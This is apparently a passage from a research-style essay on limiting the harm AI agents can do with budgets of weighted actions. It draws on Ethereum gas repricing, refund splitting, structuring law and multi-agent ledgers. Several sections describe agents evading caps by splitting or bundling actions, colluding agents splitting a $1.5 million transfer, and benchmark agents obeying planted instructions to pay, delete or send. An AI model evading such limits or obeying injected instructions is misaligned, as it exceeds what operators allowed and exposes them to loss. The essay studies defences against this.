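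In *Transaction spam attack*, Ethereum's co-founder Buterin (2016) wrote the same day that affected blocks took as long as 20 to 60 seconds to check and that the network was producing blocks two to three times more slowly. The network never stopped or split into rival ledgers. He asked the people running it to take two emergency steps: keep more data in memory and vote for a gas limit about three times lower. Lowering the limit cut the longest time a block could take to check by a similar factor. It made up for the wrong weights by reducing the whole budget, which also left less room for ordinary transactions.

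A second attack used SUICIDE, an operation that destroys a program and sends its remaining money to another account. Like the free lookups, it had a weight of zero, even when the receiving account didn't exist and the network had to create it. Perez and Livshits describe how an attacker could repeatedly create and destroy programs at very low cost, adding a new account each time until the network's computers ran short of memory.

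The developers responded by raising the costs. *EIP-150* (Buterin, 2016), one of the numbered proposals for changing Ethereum, raised EXTCODESIZE from 20 gas to 700, a factor of 35. It also raised SUICIDE, by then called SELFDESTRUCT, from 0 to 5,000, plus 25,000 if the operation created an account. The attacker then seems to have moved to weaknesses that the developers had planned to fix later, according to CoinDesk's *Ethereum Forks But Blockchain Attacks Keep On Coming*. A second upgrade adjusted more costs (Ethereum Foundation, *Hard fork no 4 spurious dragon*, 2016). Correcting the worst weight lowers the limit on harm, but the next-worst weight then determines that limit.

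### A search for the slowest program

Perez and Livshits then searched systematically for underpriced programs by replaying two and a half months of Ethereum's history and timing the operations. Gas costs didn't match computing time even for simple arithmetic. Division cost the same as multiplication but took about five times as long, and raising a number to a power cost ten times as much as division but was 40% faster. Across whole transactions after EIP-150, gas had a correlation of 0.91 with storage use but only 0.51 with computing time, which was slightly lower than before the change.

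The most underpriced operation they found was BLOCKHASH, which retrieves an identifier for a recent block. It cost 20 gas and took 768 microseconds on average. That is about 38 microseconds per unit of gas, and the target was one. At that rate, a block with a limit of 10 million gas could hold 500,000 of these operations and take more than six minutes to run. Real programs can't reach that figure, because each operation also needs inputs that cost gas, and repeated reads may come from memory instead of disk.

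To find out how slow a working program could be, Perez and Livshits used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding:

1. Generate random programs of about 4,000 operations, choosing slow operations more often.
2. Run each program and divide the gas it uses by the time it takes.
3. Build new programs by joining parts of existing ones and swapping individual operations, favouring those that used the least gas per second.
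4. Repeat.

An average transaction on the test machine used about 20 million gas per second. The first generation of programs used 1.25 million, and after 243 generations the rate had fallen to 107,000. A block full of these programs used 9.9 million gas and took 93 seconds to run, while the network produced a new block every 13 seconds. For about 74 cents per block, an attacker could have kept ordinary computers from catching up.

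The search relied heavily on BALANCE, an operation whose gas cost EIP-150 had already raised twentyfold. It succeeded without any knowledge of Ethereum because it could try many programs and had a score to improve. An agent trained to get the most out of its budget also has a score and many attempts, but it seeks value per unit charged, so it finds underpriced actions only when they are useful.

Raising the weights was one remedy, and speeding up the software was another. After Perez and Livshits reported the problem, the developers of the most popular Ethereum software made it read storage faster, which cut the time it took to run the attack programs from 76 seconds to 3. Like Railway's delay on deletions, this reduced the harm without changing the weights.

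### Prices that go out of date

Ethereum's developers have had to correct the same few operations repeatedly. The table gives costs in gas.

| Operation | Before | EIP-150 (2016) | EIP-1884 (2019) | EIP-2929 (2021) | EIP-8038 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EXTCODESIZE: read the size of a program | 20 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,100 |
| CALL: run another program | 40 | 700 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
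| BALANCE: read an account's balance | 20 | 400 | 700 | 2,600 | 3,000 |
| SLOAD: read a program's stored data | 50 | 200 | 800 | 2,100 | 2,100 |

Since 2021, these figures have applied only the first time a transaction reads a particular item. Repeat reads are charged much less because the item is already in memory. Perez and Livshits had shown that some programs ran 24 to 33 times faster when the data they needed was in memory, so no single charge could have suited both cases.

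The costs went out of date mainly because the ledger grew, and finding an account takes longer when there are more of them. The Ethereum Improvement Proposal *EIP 1884* tracks the time taken by SLOAD, a storage read, relative to its cost. The 2016 correction reduced this ratio from about 67 to 23, but it climbed back within a few million blocks and later reached about 150. The proposal raised the cost fourfold, according to a summary by the auditing firm ChainSecurity, and predicted that it would need raising again. ChainSecurity (2021) describes attacks that exploited the underpriced reads and took more than 70 seconds per block.

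Buterin and Swende (2020) wrote that the 2016 increases were too small. Their proposal, *EIP-2929*, fixed that weakness by raising the costs again, roughly threefold. They estimated that the slowest attack blocks would then take 7 to 27 seconds to process, down from 20 to 80. Tripling the weight of the worst action cuts the limit on harm to a third, provided no other action becomes the worst.

An agent's weights can go out of date for similar reasons. A weight for sending an email to every customer may suit a company with 200 customers but be much too low once it has 200,000. Ethereum's developers had a running record of how long each operation took, but a company may not notice that an action's potential harm has changed until something goes wrong.

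Raising a cost can also break programs written for the old one. In 2016, many programs subtracted 40, the old cost of a call, from their remaining gas to work out how much to pass on. Buterin had to change how calls worked, because otherwise every program that made calls would have stopped working.

The problem returned with Ethereum's next major upgrade, Glamsterdam. *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (Ethereum Foundation, 2026) reports a replay of past transactions under the new costs. Most were unaffected, and others needed only a higher gas limit, but a small group failed even with a much higher one. In October 2026, developers postponed the upgrade on Hoodi, an Ethereum test network, because auditors had found projects at risk (Ethereum Foundation, 2026). *Ethereum Sets Glamsterdam Hoodi Activation for Dec. 15* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the developers have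 since decided to proceed without changing the new costs. The upgrade does not yet have a date on the main network.

A company that corrects its agents' weights can expect similar trouble on a smaller scale. The duplicate-record job, which fitted the old budget exactly, would run out of budget with one email unsent. The company could identify the affected jobs in advance by replaying past runs under the new weights.

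### One number for several kinds of harm

Ethereum had counted processing time and lasting storage together, but Glamsterdam also meters the creation of new records separately. Reading a record takes time once, while creating one takes up storage on every computer for as long as the record exists. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (2026) explains that even when prices are right relative to each other, a single limit leaves some resources overused and others idle as the mix of programs changes. It found that this mix varies over time and between networks.

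The harms agents can cause are at least as varied. Mohammadi suggests separate budgets for losses that have no common unit, since leaked data, a service outage and a damaged reputation are hard to express in dollars. If each kind of harm has its own budget, the worst-ratio bound applies to each budget separately. A company could then allow plenty of small payments without also allowing more emails containing personal data. But it would need a weight for every action under every budget, so there would be more weights to get wrong.

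Separate limits don't prevent harms from combining, and Ethereum has the same problem. *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) describes an attack called NURGLE that creates accounts in a pattern chosen to unbalance the tree-shaped data structure that stores the ledger. Each operation follows the gas rules, but together they slow later searches for everyone. The gas fees cover creating the accounts but not the slower searches.

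### Where the comparison with agents fails

Ethereum's developers can measure most of what their weights represent. Silva, Ng and Dietrichs (2025) set the planned costs in *EIP-8038* by building test blocks that repeat one operation different numbers of times, running them on a copy of the ledger as it stood in March 2026, and working out how much time each repetition added. They converted the time to gas at 75 million units per second, so an operation that takes 40 microseconds costs 3,000 gas. When competing versions of Ethereum's software ran at different speeds, they normally based the cost on the slowest.

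*An Adaptive Gas Cost Mechanism for Ethereum* (2017) points out that a single operation can follow several paths through the software, with different demands, so researchers have to test them all. They can repeat those tests without hurting anyone, but a company can't repeatedly delete its production database to see how often the loss is serious. It can restore a copy and time the recovery, but that doesn't reveal how many customers would leave or whether a missing record would matter in a lawsuit two years later. Purchases are the agent actions most like Ethereum operations in this respect, because payment records eventually show how much money the company recovered.

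The same gap limits any search for actions whose weights are too low. A genetic algorithm could use a simulated company to look for the most harmful runs within an agent's budget. But it would need a score for harm, and that score would come from people making much the same judgements that produced the weights. The search could find unexpected combinations of harms that the designers already knew how to score, though it would miss a harm that nobody had thought to include.

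The Ethereum network also quickly regained speed once the attack subsided, and its developers could study what had happened and correct the costs. But an agent that finds a deletion with too low a weight may permanently destroy something the first time it uses it.

Companies do have one advantage over Ethereum, which is that they control both the weights and the tools their agents have. Anyone can submit a program to Ethereum, and changing a gas cost requires independent teams to agree and thousands of computers to update. When a company discovers a problem, it can double the weight of an email or remove the mail program the same afternoon.

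## Can an agent stay under budget by splitting or bundling its work?

Correct weights don't determine how much harm an agent can do within its budget, because the agent often chooses how many actions a job takes. It can split one large action into many small ones, or bundle many operations into one action. Either can change the total charge while the harm stays the same. An agent may do this without trying to evade anything. If it can't issue a large refund, it may try several small ones just to finish the job. Bundling is also routine in programming, where people regularly replace a hundred commands with one.

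When the charge for an action jumps at a threshold, an agent can save budget by splitting the action into smaller ones. Suppose the customer-service agent can also pay refunds, and the company charges 1 unit for a refund of up to $500 and 20 units for a larger one. One $5,000 refund uses the whole budget of 20 units, but ten $500 refunds pay out the same amount and use only 10. Splitting saves budget on any total above $500 and up to $9,500, which takes nineteen refunds and uses 19 units.

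The same rule has a worse flaw for larger amounts. A single refund of $1 million also uses 20 units of the budget, so the agent can pay out at most $10,000 in small refunds but any amount in one large refund. A per-action cap of $5,000 would fix this, because the most the agent could then pay out is the $10,000 in small refunds.

Some commercial tools apply a threshold to each request and keep no total. Amazon Web Services (AWS) lets operators write rules for agents in a language called Cedar. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the service checks every request against these rules before the agent reaches a tool. An example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits a user named John to process refunds of less than $500. The decision depends only on who is asking, which tool they want and what they enter, so an operator who also wants to limit the total has to track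 it elsewhere.

### One command, many operations

If every call to a tool counts the same against the budget, an agent can stay under budget by bundling several actions into one call. In the earlier example, the program stopped the agent from deleting a second duplicate record, which would have taken the total to 25. If the delete tool accepts a list, one call can remove both records for 10 units, bringing the total to 15. That is what the customer wanted. But a call that deletes every customer record the company has would also count as 10 units.

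*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models divide a limited budget among six problems. In the version with tools, any command that performs a computation uses one unit of the budget, however many computations it contains. Running a program, searching a file and sorting a list all count, but writing a program to a file and recording an answer are free. An agent can therefore write a program that does a thousand calculations and run it for one unit, while doing them in separate commands would use a thousand units.

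Other rules limit how much work an agent can bundle. Several commands in one reply count separately, and a command that fails still uses one unit of the budget. The software also blocks any command that counts against the budget and touches more than one problem, so an agent can't solve all six with a single script.

The budgets range from 1 to 32 commands for six problems. With a budget of one command, Claude Opus 4.8 still solved an average of 4.5 of the six mathematics problems. Reasoning in its messages didn't count against the budget, so the score doesn't show how much work it bundled into the command. A command is a reasonable unit for measuring how models allocate effort, but it would be a poor one for limiting harm, because one command can delete a single file or a whole disk.

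The obvious correction is to charge 10 units per record instead of per call, but then the program has to know how many records a call will affect. If the call lists the records, the program can count them. If the agent asks to delete every customer who hasn't ordered since 2020, the program must query the database first. If the agent submits a script it has written, running it may be the only way to find out.

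A company can avoid predicting how many deletions a script will make by charging for them at the database. If the database reports each deletion to the budget program and waits for approval, a script that makes a thousand deletions incurs a thousand charges. Ethereum similarly charges gas for each operation as a program runs. If the gas runs out, the network undoes the program's changes. Many databases can also undo a half-finished job, but a company can't take back emails that were sent before the budget ran out.

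### Which charges resist both?

Let p(x) be the charge for a refund of x dollars, and assume that the harm depends only on the total paid out. Splitting never saves budget if the whole costs no more than its parts:

p(x + y) ≤ p(x) + p(y)

Bundling never saves budget if the whole costs no less than its parts:

p(x + y) ≥ p(x) + p(y)

A charge that meets both conditions must satisfy p(x + y) = p(x) + p(y) for all amounts. Since any refund is a whole number of cents, adding one cent at a time gives

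p(n cents) = n × p(1 cent)

So the charge has to be proportional to the amount. The same holds for quantities that don't come in whole units, as long as charges are never negative. The table compares some common alternatives.

| Charge for a refund of x dollars | One refund of $5,000 | Ten refunds of $500 | What saves budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 up to $500, 20 above | 20 | 10 | Splitting |
| x² / 1,000,000 | 25 | 2.5 | Splitting |
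| 1 per refund | 1 | 10 | Bundling |
| Square root of x | 71 | 224 | Bundling |
| 1 + x/500 | 11 | 20 | Bundling |
| x/500 | 10 | 10 | Neither |

Some savings are legitimate. If every refund does a small fixed amount of harm as well as costing the company money, a weight of 1 + x/500 may be accurate, and an agent that combines refunds really does less harm. Ethereum's base charge of 21,000 gas per transaction is similar, since each transaction takes some work to process whatever it contains.

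Rounding affects whether an agent can save budget by splitting or bundling refunds. If each refund uses 1 unit for every $500 or part of $500, the agent has no reason to split, and bundling saves at most one unit for each refund it eliminates. If only complete $500 amounts count, refunds of $499 use no units, so an agent could pay out any amount in small refunds without using the budget.

Economists and computer scientists have studied a closely related problem in the sale of data. *The Design of Arbitrage-Free Data Pricing Schemes* (Deep and Koutris, 2016) considers a seller who charges for answers to questions about a database and wants to prevent arbitrage, which means getting information for less than its listed price. The seller must never charge more for one question than for another that reveals the same information and more, or more for two questions asked together than for the same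 two asked separately. *Dealer* (2020) applies the same conditions to selling machine-learning models, where a buyer might combine two cheap, inaccurate models into a better one.

These conditions rule out savings from splitting but not from bundling. A data seller can accept savings from bundling, because bulk discounts are common and two answers often overlap. *A Theory of Pricing Private Data* (2012) shows that the square root of an arbitrage-free price is also arbitrage-free. Charging a safety budget the square root of each refund's dollar amount would be dangerous. A budget of 100 would allow only four refunds of $500 but a single refund of $10,000, and a budget of 1,000 would allow one of $1 million.

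Preventing splitting can also make small purchases expensive. Deep and Koutris prove that if the price may depend on the answer and arbitrage is prevented, any question can cost at least half as much as the whole dataset for some databases.

### Charging for the rise in a running total

A proportional charge is wrong when harm is not proportional to the amount. A company might barely notice losing $1,000 but go bankrupt after losing $1 million, so the last $1,000 does far more harm than the first. If the program charges x²/10,000 units for a refund of x dollars, one $1,000 refund uses 100 units of the budget, but ten $100 refunds use 1 unit each, or 10 in total.

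The remedy is to apply the formula to the running total and charge each action for the increase:

charge = Φ(total after the action) − Φ(total before it)

Φ, the Greek letter phi, stands for whatever function describes how harm grows with the total. With Φ equal to the total squared divided by 10,000, the ten refunds now cost the following:

| Refund of $100 | Total before | Total after | Charge |
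|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $0 | $100 | 1 |
| 2nd | $100 | $200 | 3 |
| 3rd | $200 | $300 | 5 |
| 4th to 9th | $300 | $900 | 72 |
| 10th | $900 | $1,000 | 19 |
| All ten | $0 | $1,000 | 100 |

A refund of $700 followed by one of $300 costs 49 + 51, also 100 in total. Bundling makes no difference either, because the charge for $1,000 depends only on the total refunded before and after. Deep and Koutris price a series of questions in the same way. A buyer who asks several questions pays in total the price of the whole set, not the sum of the separate prices.

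A running total can also handle the case of the thirty backups, where fixed weights failed. Φ could rise by 1 for each of the first 29 deletions and by 1,000 for the thirtieth. A budget of 100 would then allow every deletion except the one that destroys the last copy. But this works only if Φ starts at the right value. If ten backups had already failed by themselves, the agent's twentieth deletion would destroy the last copy for a charge of 1. To prevent this, the program would have to check how many copies exist, as an impact measure would.

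The shape of Φ makes a practical difference only when refunds share a budget with other actions. If a budget covers only refunds, a budget of 400 under the squared formula is equivalent to a plain limit of $2,000. In a shared budget, at the weights used earlier, the first $100 refund uses as much of the budget as one edited draft, while the tenth uses almost as much as five emails. The more an agent has already refunded, the more of its other work it would have to give up to issue another $100 refund.

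The disadvantage is that there is no longer a fixed table of weights, so an operator can't work out a refund's weight without knowing what the agent has already done.

### Chen's no-splitting theorem

Chen's *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* turns this into a theorem. Let E₀ be the running total of exposure before a series of actions and E_T the total afterwards. If every action pays for the rise in Φ that it causes, then

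total charge = Φ(E_T) − Φ(E₀)

Each action's charge is the increase in Φ from where the previous charge ended, so the intermediate values cancel when the program adds up the charges. The total charge for a given increase in exposure is therefore the same however the agent divides it. Φ must start at zero and never fall, but it can otherwise have any shape.

The algebra would work for any running total, including a meaningless one. Two assumptions connect it to real losses:

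- The program can observe how much each action adds, knows whose account it belongs to, and updates the total before pricing the next action.
- The likely loss depends on the agent's earlier actions only through the running total, apart from outside conditions that the agent cannot reset by splitting its work, opening a new session or relabelling an action.

According to the paper, simple designs let agents reset those conditions, and preventing this is the main task in deciding what a running total should cover. In the refund example, the total might include all refunds by one company in one currency over the past month. The paper calls this scope a boundary, and the theorem applies only within a single boundary.

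Suppose the company keeps separate totals for refunds and store credit and applies the squared formula to each. An agent that pays a customer $1,000 in refunds incurs a charge of 100. If it pays $500 in refunds and $500 in store credit, it incurs 25 for each, or 50 in total. With ten such categories, the charge for the same $1,000 could fall to 10. A proportional charge would remove this saving as long as every category draws on the same budget, because each dollar would add the same charge in any category.

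*Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) treats splitting inside one boundary as solved. It adds a rule that combines the totals when one operator controls several boundaries, including boundaries that belong to different accounts or agents.

### Do free small payments reopen the gap?

The Actuarial Action Interface, the insurance-style system in *Insuring Every Action*, requires no budget units for small payments. Chen tested the system and found that this lets an agent avoid the budget limit by splitting a large payment. A single $500 refund required 675 units, so with a budget of 500 units the system replaced it with a draft for a person to approve. Ten $50 coupons each fell under the cap for small payments, so the agent could give away the same $500 without using any of its budget.

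Chen's answer is to make the free allowance apply to the total instead of to each payment. The program adds up what an agent has promised one customer of one merchant over a rolling period, and sets

Φ(E) = 1.5 × (E − 50)

for totals above $50, and zero below that. The first coupon is still free, but each of the other nine now costs 75 units. Together they cost 675, the same as the single refund.

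This makes the charges equal, but an agent whose budget is too small for the whole payment can still make part of it by splitting. With 500 units, the agent could issue seven coupons for 450 units before the program stopped it, and so give away $350. The program would have refused the single $500 refund. Chen therefore adds a rule that when a payment comes in several parts, the program works out the total charge before it lets any part go ahead. The ten coupons come to 675 units, which is over the budget, so the program stops them all. It also sorts the actions in a group into a standard order, so that an agent can't get more through by rearranging them.

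It is debatable whether the seven coupons were a failure. The budget of 500 was always large enough for about $383 in payments, and the system would have accepted a single refund of that size. The extra rule is useful when half a transaction is worse than none, as with a payment that a customer needs in full. But it depends on the program recognising the ten coupons as parts of one payment before the first goes out. If the agent decides on one coupon at a time, the program can't add them up in advance, and only the running total limits the agent.

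The evidence is also thin. Chen tested the fix for the loophole with one scripted example, using a ledger held in memory and a fixed time period. This shows that the arithmetic works, but the test didn't include an agent looking for other ways to divide its payments.

### Splitting a $1.5 million transfer

Mohammadi tried splitting on a larger scale in the purchasing simulation. Each order was capped at $50,000 and each agent had a rate limit, so a group of colluding agents divided a $1.5 million transfer into orders that met both limits. The full amount went through. Together with ordinary purchases, it raised the company's real exposure to 3.9 times the $250,000 it was willing to accept.

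With a shared budget of $250,000, the agents could get only $459,000 of the transfer through, however finely they divided it. Splitting did not help because the charge is proportional to an order's value, so thirty orders of $50,000 would have incurred the same total charge as three hundred of $5,000. The attackers took nearly all of the roughly $481,000 in orders that the budget allows.

The result follows almost directly from the proportional charge, so the simulation mainly confirms that the accounting matches the algebra. The budget kept the company's exposure within its limit, but it did not stop the theft or reserve any of the budget for honest purchases. A proportional charge also does not help when attackers change the label instead of the size, as in the earlier test where they passed off final transfers as refundable.

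### Cash deposits below $10,000

Banks have dealt with splitting for decades. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, a bank must report a cash deposit or withdrawal of more than $10,000. A person with $45,000 in cash could avoid the report by making five deposits of $9,000.

The law deals with this partly by requiring a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. This rule catches five deposits made on a Monday morning but not one deposit a day for a week, because the total resets each day.

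Congress therefore made splitting a crime in 1986. Anyone who divides up cash transactions to avoid a report can go to prison for up to five years, whatever the size of each deposit and however many days or banks are involved. The offence, called structuring, depends on the person's purpose, so it applies even when the money is legal. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,000 a week and deposits it every Friday has done nothing wrong, but one who takes in $11,000 and holds back $2,000 to avoid the report has committed a crime.

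Courts have found purpose hard to judge even in people. Waldemar Ratzlaf, a gambler who owed a casino $160,000, went from bank to bank buying cheques for just under $10,000 each. In 1994 the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors hadn't proved he knew that structuring was illegal. Congress removed that requirement later that year.

A program that enforces an agent's budget is in a worse position than a court. Ten refunds of $500 could be one refund split up or refunds to ten customers with genuine complaints, and the program may have no evidence except the payments. Even if the agent's written reasoning mentions the limit, punishing the agent afterwards would not deter it as prison deters a depositor. Adding up the amounts requires no evidence of purpose, so it is the part of the law that applies best to agents.

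Banks must also report patterns that look like structuring, even when no single deposit passes the threshold. A company could similarly have an employee review any long run of $499 refunds. A mistaken report means some paperwork for a bank, and a mistaken review would take the employee a few minutes, but a budget that treats ten honest refunds as one dishonest refund leaves customers unpaid.

### Steps that do harm only together

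Splitting and bundling both divide a quantity differently among actions, such as dollars or deleted records, and the program could in principle measure that quantity. But some harm comes from combining different actions that are each safe alone, such as reading a confidential file and then emailing it to an outsider.

No set of fixed weights can stop this without also stopping harmless work. Let r be the charge for reading a confidential file and e the charge for an outside email. Suppose the company wants to allow one job that needs two reads and another that needs two emails. Then

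2r ≤ B and 2e ≤ B

Adding these together and dividing by two gives

r + e ≤ B

So any weights that allow both harmless jobs also allow the leak. Giving reads and emails separate budgets doesn't help, because budgets that allow two reads and two emails also allow one of each.

Chen's theorem allows a running total to track more than one quantity, which can work better. The program could count the records an agent has read and the outside emails it has sent, and multiply the two counts to get Φ. An email would then add 1 unit if the agent had read one record and 5,000 if it had read 5,000. Ordinary correspondence would use little of the budget, while a mass leak would exceed any normal budget. Splitting the emails or the reads still wouldn't reduce the total charge, which depends only on the final counts.

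However, the formula ignores the order of actions. An agent that sends one email and then reads 5,000 records is also charged 5,000 units, although it has leaked nothing. This breaks the theorem's assumption that the likely loss depends on past actions only through the running total. The paper notes that an agent could then lower its charges by choosing the order of its actions.

Designers also have to think of each dangerous combination beforehand. An agent with 100 tools has 4,950 possible pairs and 161,700 possible sets of three, nearly all of them harmless. Even repeated use of one tool can be dangerous. A postcode, a date of birth and a person's sex each match thousands of people, but together they often identify one. Charging for the rise in a running total could make the last of these answers use far more of the budget than the others, but only if someone had recognised the combination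 as identifying.

The company could catch some cases more simply by making permissions depend on what the agent has already done. For example, it could forbid outside emails once the agent has read a confidential file, whatever remains in the budget. But the customer-service agent reads a private record before almost every email it sends, and the email usually goes to the customer whose record it read. To allow those emails, the program would have to check whose information each email contains.

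## What happens when the work is spread over many agents?

A budget limits only the actions that count against it. If a company runs N agents and gives each one a budget of B, together they can spend N × B. A budget of 20 lets the customer-service agent delete two records. Fifty such agents, each with its own budget, could delete 100 records without any of them exceeding it.

The remedy depends on why the agents' actions add up. When an agent delegates part of its job, the operator can make its helpers share its budget. When agents coordinate, they may divide a large job among budgets that nobody has connected. Agents with no contact can also react the same way to the same event, such as a price alert. Because these agents exchange no messages, an operator can detect the problem only by adding up the actions of all of them.

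### Dividing one budget among sub-agents

The usual rule for delegation is that the budgets of sub-agents, the agents that another agent puts to work, come out of the parent's budget. *Agent Contracts* (2026) requires

b₁ + b₂ + … + bₖ ≤ B

where B is the parent's budget and each b is what one sub-agent receives. It suggests holding back 10% to 15% for unexpected costs and returning whatever a finished agent hasn't used to a common pool. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) adds the parent's own spending to the left-hand side and checks the sum before the run starts. If the rule holds for every parent, the whole tree of agents stays within the budget at the top, however many levels it has.

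*Agent Contracts* tested the rule on 50 research topics, with one agent searching, one analysing and one writing the report. The allocations never exceeded the total. In one trial, though, an agent allowed 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the program halted it, because nobody knows how many tokens a call to a model will use until the call ends. A charge set in advance, such as 10 units for a deletion, avoids this problem.

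*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes budgets that can only shrink as work passes down a chain of agents. A sub-agent can spend no more than its parent has left, so if the parent has used 5 of its 20 units, the sub-agent can use at most 15. The paper's proof compares each agent with the one above it. By itself, that comparison would let two sub-agents of the same parent spend 15 units each, so the program also has to add up their spending.

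### A payment that arrives late

Dividing the budget correctly isn't enough if messages can go missing. In *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, Zhu and Wang (2026) give an example in which a user authorises two payments and a coordinating agent passes one to agent A and the other to agent B.

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply gets lost.
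3. The software controlling A stops waiting, assumes that A has failed and returns its unit to the coordinator.
4. B receives that unit and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The agents have now made three payments on a budget of two, although every step looked reasonable. Zhu and Wang would keep A's unit charged until the program has a verified receipt or proof that the payment didn't happen and no longer can. If neither arrives, the unit stays unavailable permanently. A company with an unreliable payment service could therefore lose part of its budget to payments that nobody made.

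Budgets also need careful counting when several agents pass their work to one reviewer. If two of them each pass on the same 5 unused units, the reviewer has 5 units, not 10. Zhu and Wang give every unit exactly one owner at a time. Spending stayed within the budget in their tests, which included deliberately crashing two programs that shared a database. The guarantee assumes that every payment passes through a trusted gateway that recognises repeated requests.

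### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi simulated purchasing by agents that each had their own limits but no shared limit on their total. He varied the number of agents while keeping the company's tolerance at $250,000 and each agent's order cap and rate limit fixed. The dollar figures below are calculated from his ratios.

| Agents | Exposure relative to the tolerance | Exposure in dollars | Per agent |
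|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within it | Under $250,000 | Under $25,000 |
| 50 | 2.4 times | $600,000 | $12,000 |
| 200 | 9.7 times | $2.4 million | $12,000 |
| 1,000 | 48 times | $12 million | $12,000 |

With one shared budget, the exposure stayed at about 0.48 times the tolerance, or $120,000, whatever the size of the fleet.

Each agent adds about $12,000, so local limits stop being enough at roughly 21 agents. The figure of 48 depends heavily on the fixed tolerance, since a company with a thousand purchasing agents could probably afford to lose more than a company with ten. If the tolerance grew in proportion to the number of agents, the overdraw would stay at 2.4 times.

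At fifty agents, the price alert causes the overdraw. Only about 24 of the roughly 149 proposed purchases come from calm periods, and at the average loss per purchase, those would lose about $96,000. In a fleet of a thousand, losses from calm-period purchases alone would be nearly eight times the tolerance. A fleet that large needs a shared total even if its agents never react to the same event.

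### Do real agents react alike?

The simulation assumes that one event can set off many agents, so Mohammadi looked for this in 38,452 recorded runs from two public benchmarks, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In τ-bench, he treated repeated runs of the same task as a fleet. Agents with the same task took the same kinds of external action far more often than expected by chance. This is to be expected, because agents given the same refund request, for example, will tend to issue a refund.

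AgentDojo is more informative, because its agents were working on different tasks when they came across the same planted instruction. Mohammadi examined 35 planted instructions that each appeared in at least 20 runs. On average, an instruction led to the same external effect in 84% of the fleet, and the lowest figure was 48%. He identified effects by broad verbs such as "pay", "delete" and "send", which may have made the agents look more alike than they were.

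Muruaga cites a competition in which planted instructions worked on all 13 leading models tested, but in only 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, so the 84% is not the chance that a current agent will obey an attacker. Still, a few instructions may work nearly every time even when the average is low, and an attacker who finds one can use it on every agent that runs the same model.

Adding more agents doesn't dilute a risk they share. Suppose each agent's loss has variance σ² and any two losses have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss across N agents is

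σ²/N + (1 − 1/N) × ρσ²

As N grows, the first term approaches zero and the second approaches ρσ². If 100 agents each have an independent 1% chance of a $10,000 mistake, more than five mistakes are very unlikely. If they all make the mistake together, there is a 1% chance of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10,000 in both cases. Nagaraj and Lee, economists at the US Federal Reserve, prove a similar result in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) for the average of the worst outcomes when all the agents use one model. They describe their numbers as illustrative.

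*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) explains that economists call this common exposure and distinguish it from contagion, in which trouble spreads from one institution to the next. Agents can suffer from both. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of language-model agents recommend unfamiliar songs. When the agents could see how often others had recommended each song, they generally followed the crowd far more than people do, and their runaway favourites were less likely to be corrected. Recommending a song does no lasting damage, but purchasing agents that can see each other's orders might copy those orders in the same way.

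In markets, agents can also affect each other without seeing anyone's choices. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) models wealth-management agents that run on a few shared models. When many of them sell, prices fall, and the lower prices feed into every agent's next risk check.

### When recovery fails for everyone at once

A shared budget adds up the agents' charges, but those charges can be calculated as if losses were unrelated. That is why 59% of runs overdrew despite the shared budget when Mohammadi's price alert also made recoveries worse.

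The size of the loss depends on when the agents buy, because an order loses 25% of its value on average before the rush and 75% during it. If they place x dollars of the roughly $481,000 that the budget allows before the rush and the rest during it, the average loss is

0.25x + 0.75 × (481,000 − x) ≈ 361,000 − 0.5x

This exceeds $250,000 whenever x is below about $222,000. A quiet period before the rush makes an overdraw more likely, because the agents have more budget left to spend while the charges are too low.

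The company could always charge orders at the bad-case rate of 0.75 times their value. However, the budget would then hold only $333,000 of orders, and a rush that filled it would still lose the full $250,000 on average. Mohammadi suggests that operators declare which workflows depend on the same conditions, so that each further order in such a group costs more than the last. This requires someone to foresee the connection, a problem Mohammadi leaves open.

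### One ledger for all the agents

A shared total works only if two agents can't spend the same units. Suppose two customer-service agents share a budget of 20 units and have 10 left, and deleting a record uses 10. If both check the balance at the same moment, each finds enough units and deletes a record, which takes the total spent to 30.

Mohammadi's program prevents this by reserving units before an agent acts. In one uninterrupted step, it checks that

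units reserved + units spent + new charge ≤ B

and reserves the new charge. It confirms the reservation when the action takes effect and cancels it if the agent abandons the action. In the example, whichever agent asked first would reserve the last 10 units, and the program would refuse the other.

In Mohammadi's test, reserving and confirming took less than three millionths of a second, but the ledger existed only in one computer's memory. A ledger in production use would have to save every entry to disk. If several computers kept the ledger, they would also have to agree before allowing any spending that might exceed the limit.

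Zhu and Wang show that two groups of agents that have lost contact can't both be free to spend the same unit of the budget, because neither can tell whether the other has already spent it. The operator can either divide the budget beforehand, so that each group keeps working with its own share, or keep a single pool and stop any group that loses contact with it. Dividing the budget wastes some of it. If two customer-service agents have 10 units each, one of them can't make a second deletion even when the other has nothing to delete.

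### Budgets inside budgets

A single pool has the opposite weakness, because one busy or malfunctioning agent can empty it. Mohammadi therefore nests the budgets, so that each action must fit within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company that owns them.

The smaller budgets can add up to more than the company's, although the rule in *Agent Contracts* forbids this. For example, two workflows could each have 60% of the company's budget. This suits work that comes in bursts, and it is safe because the program also checks the company's total. But either workflow might get less than its full 60%.

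In the simulation, when a rogue workflow shared a single budget with a second one, the second could do only 48% of its work. Adding a separate 60% limit on workflow spending raised that to 89%, and total spending still stayed within the company's limit.

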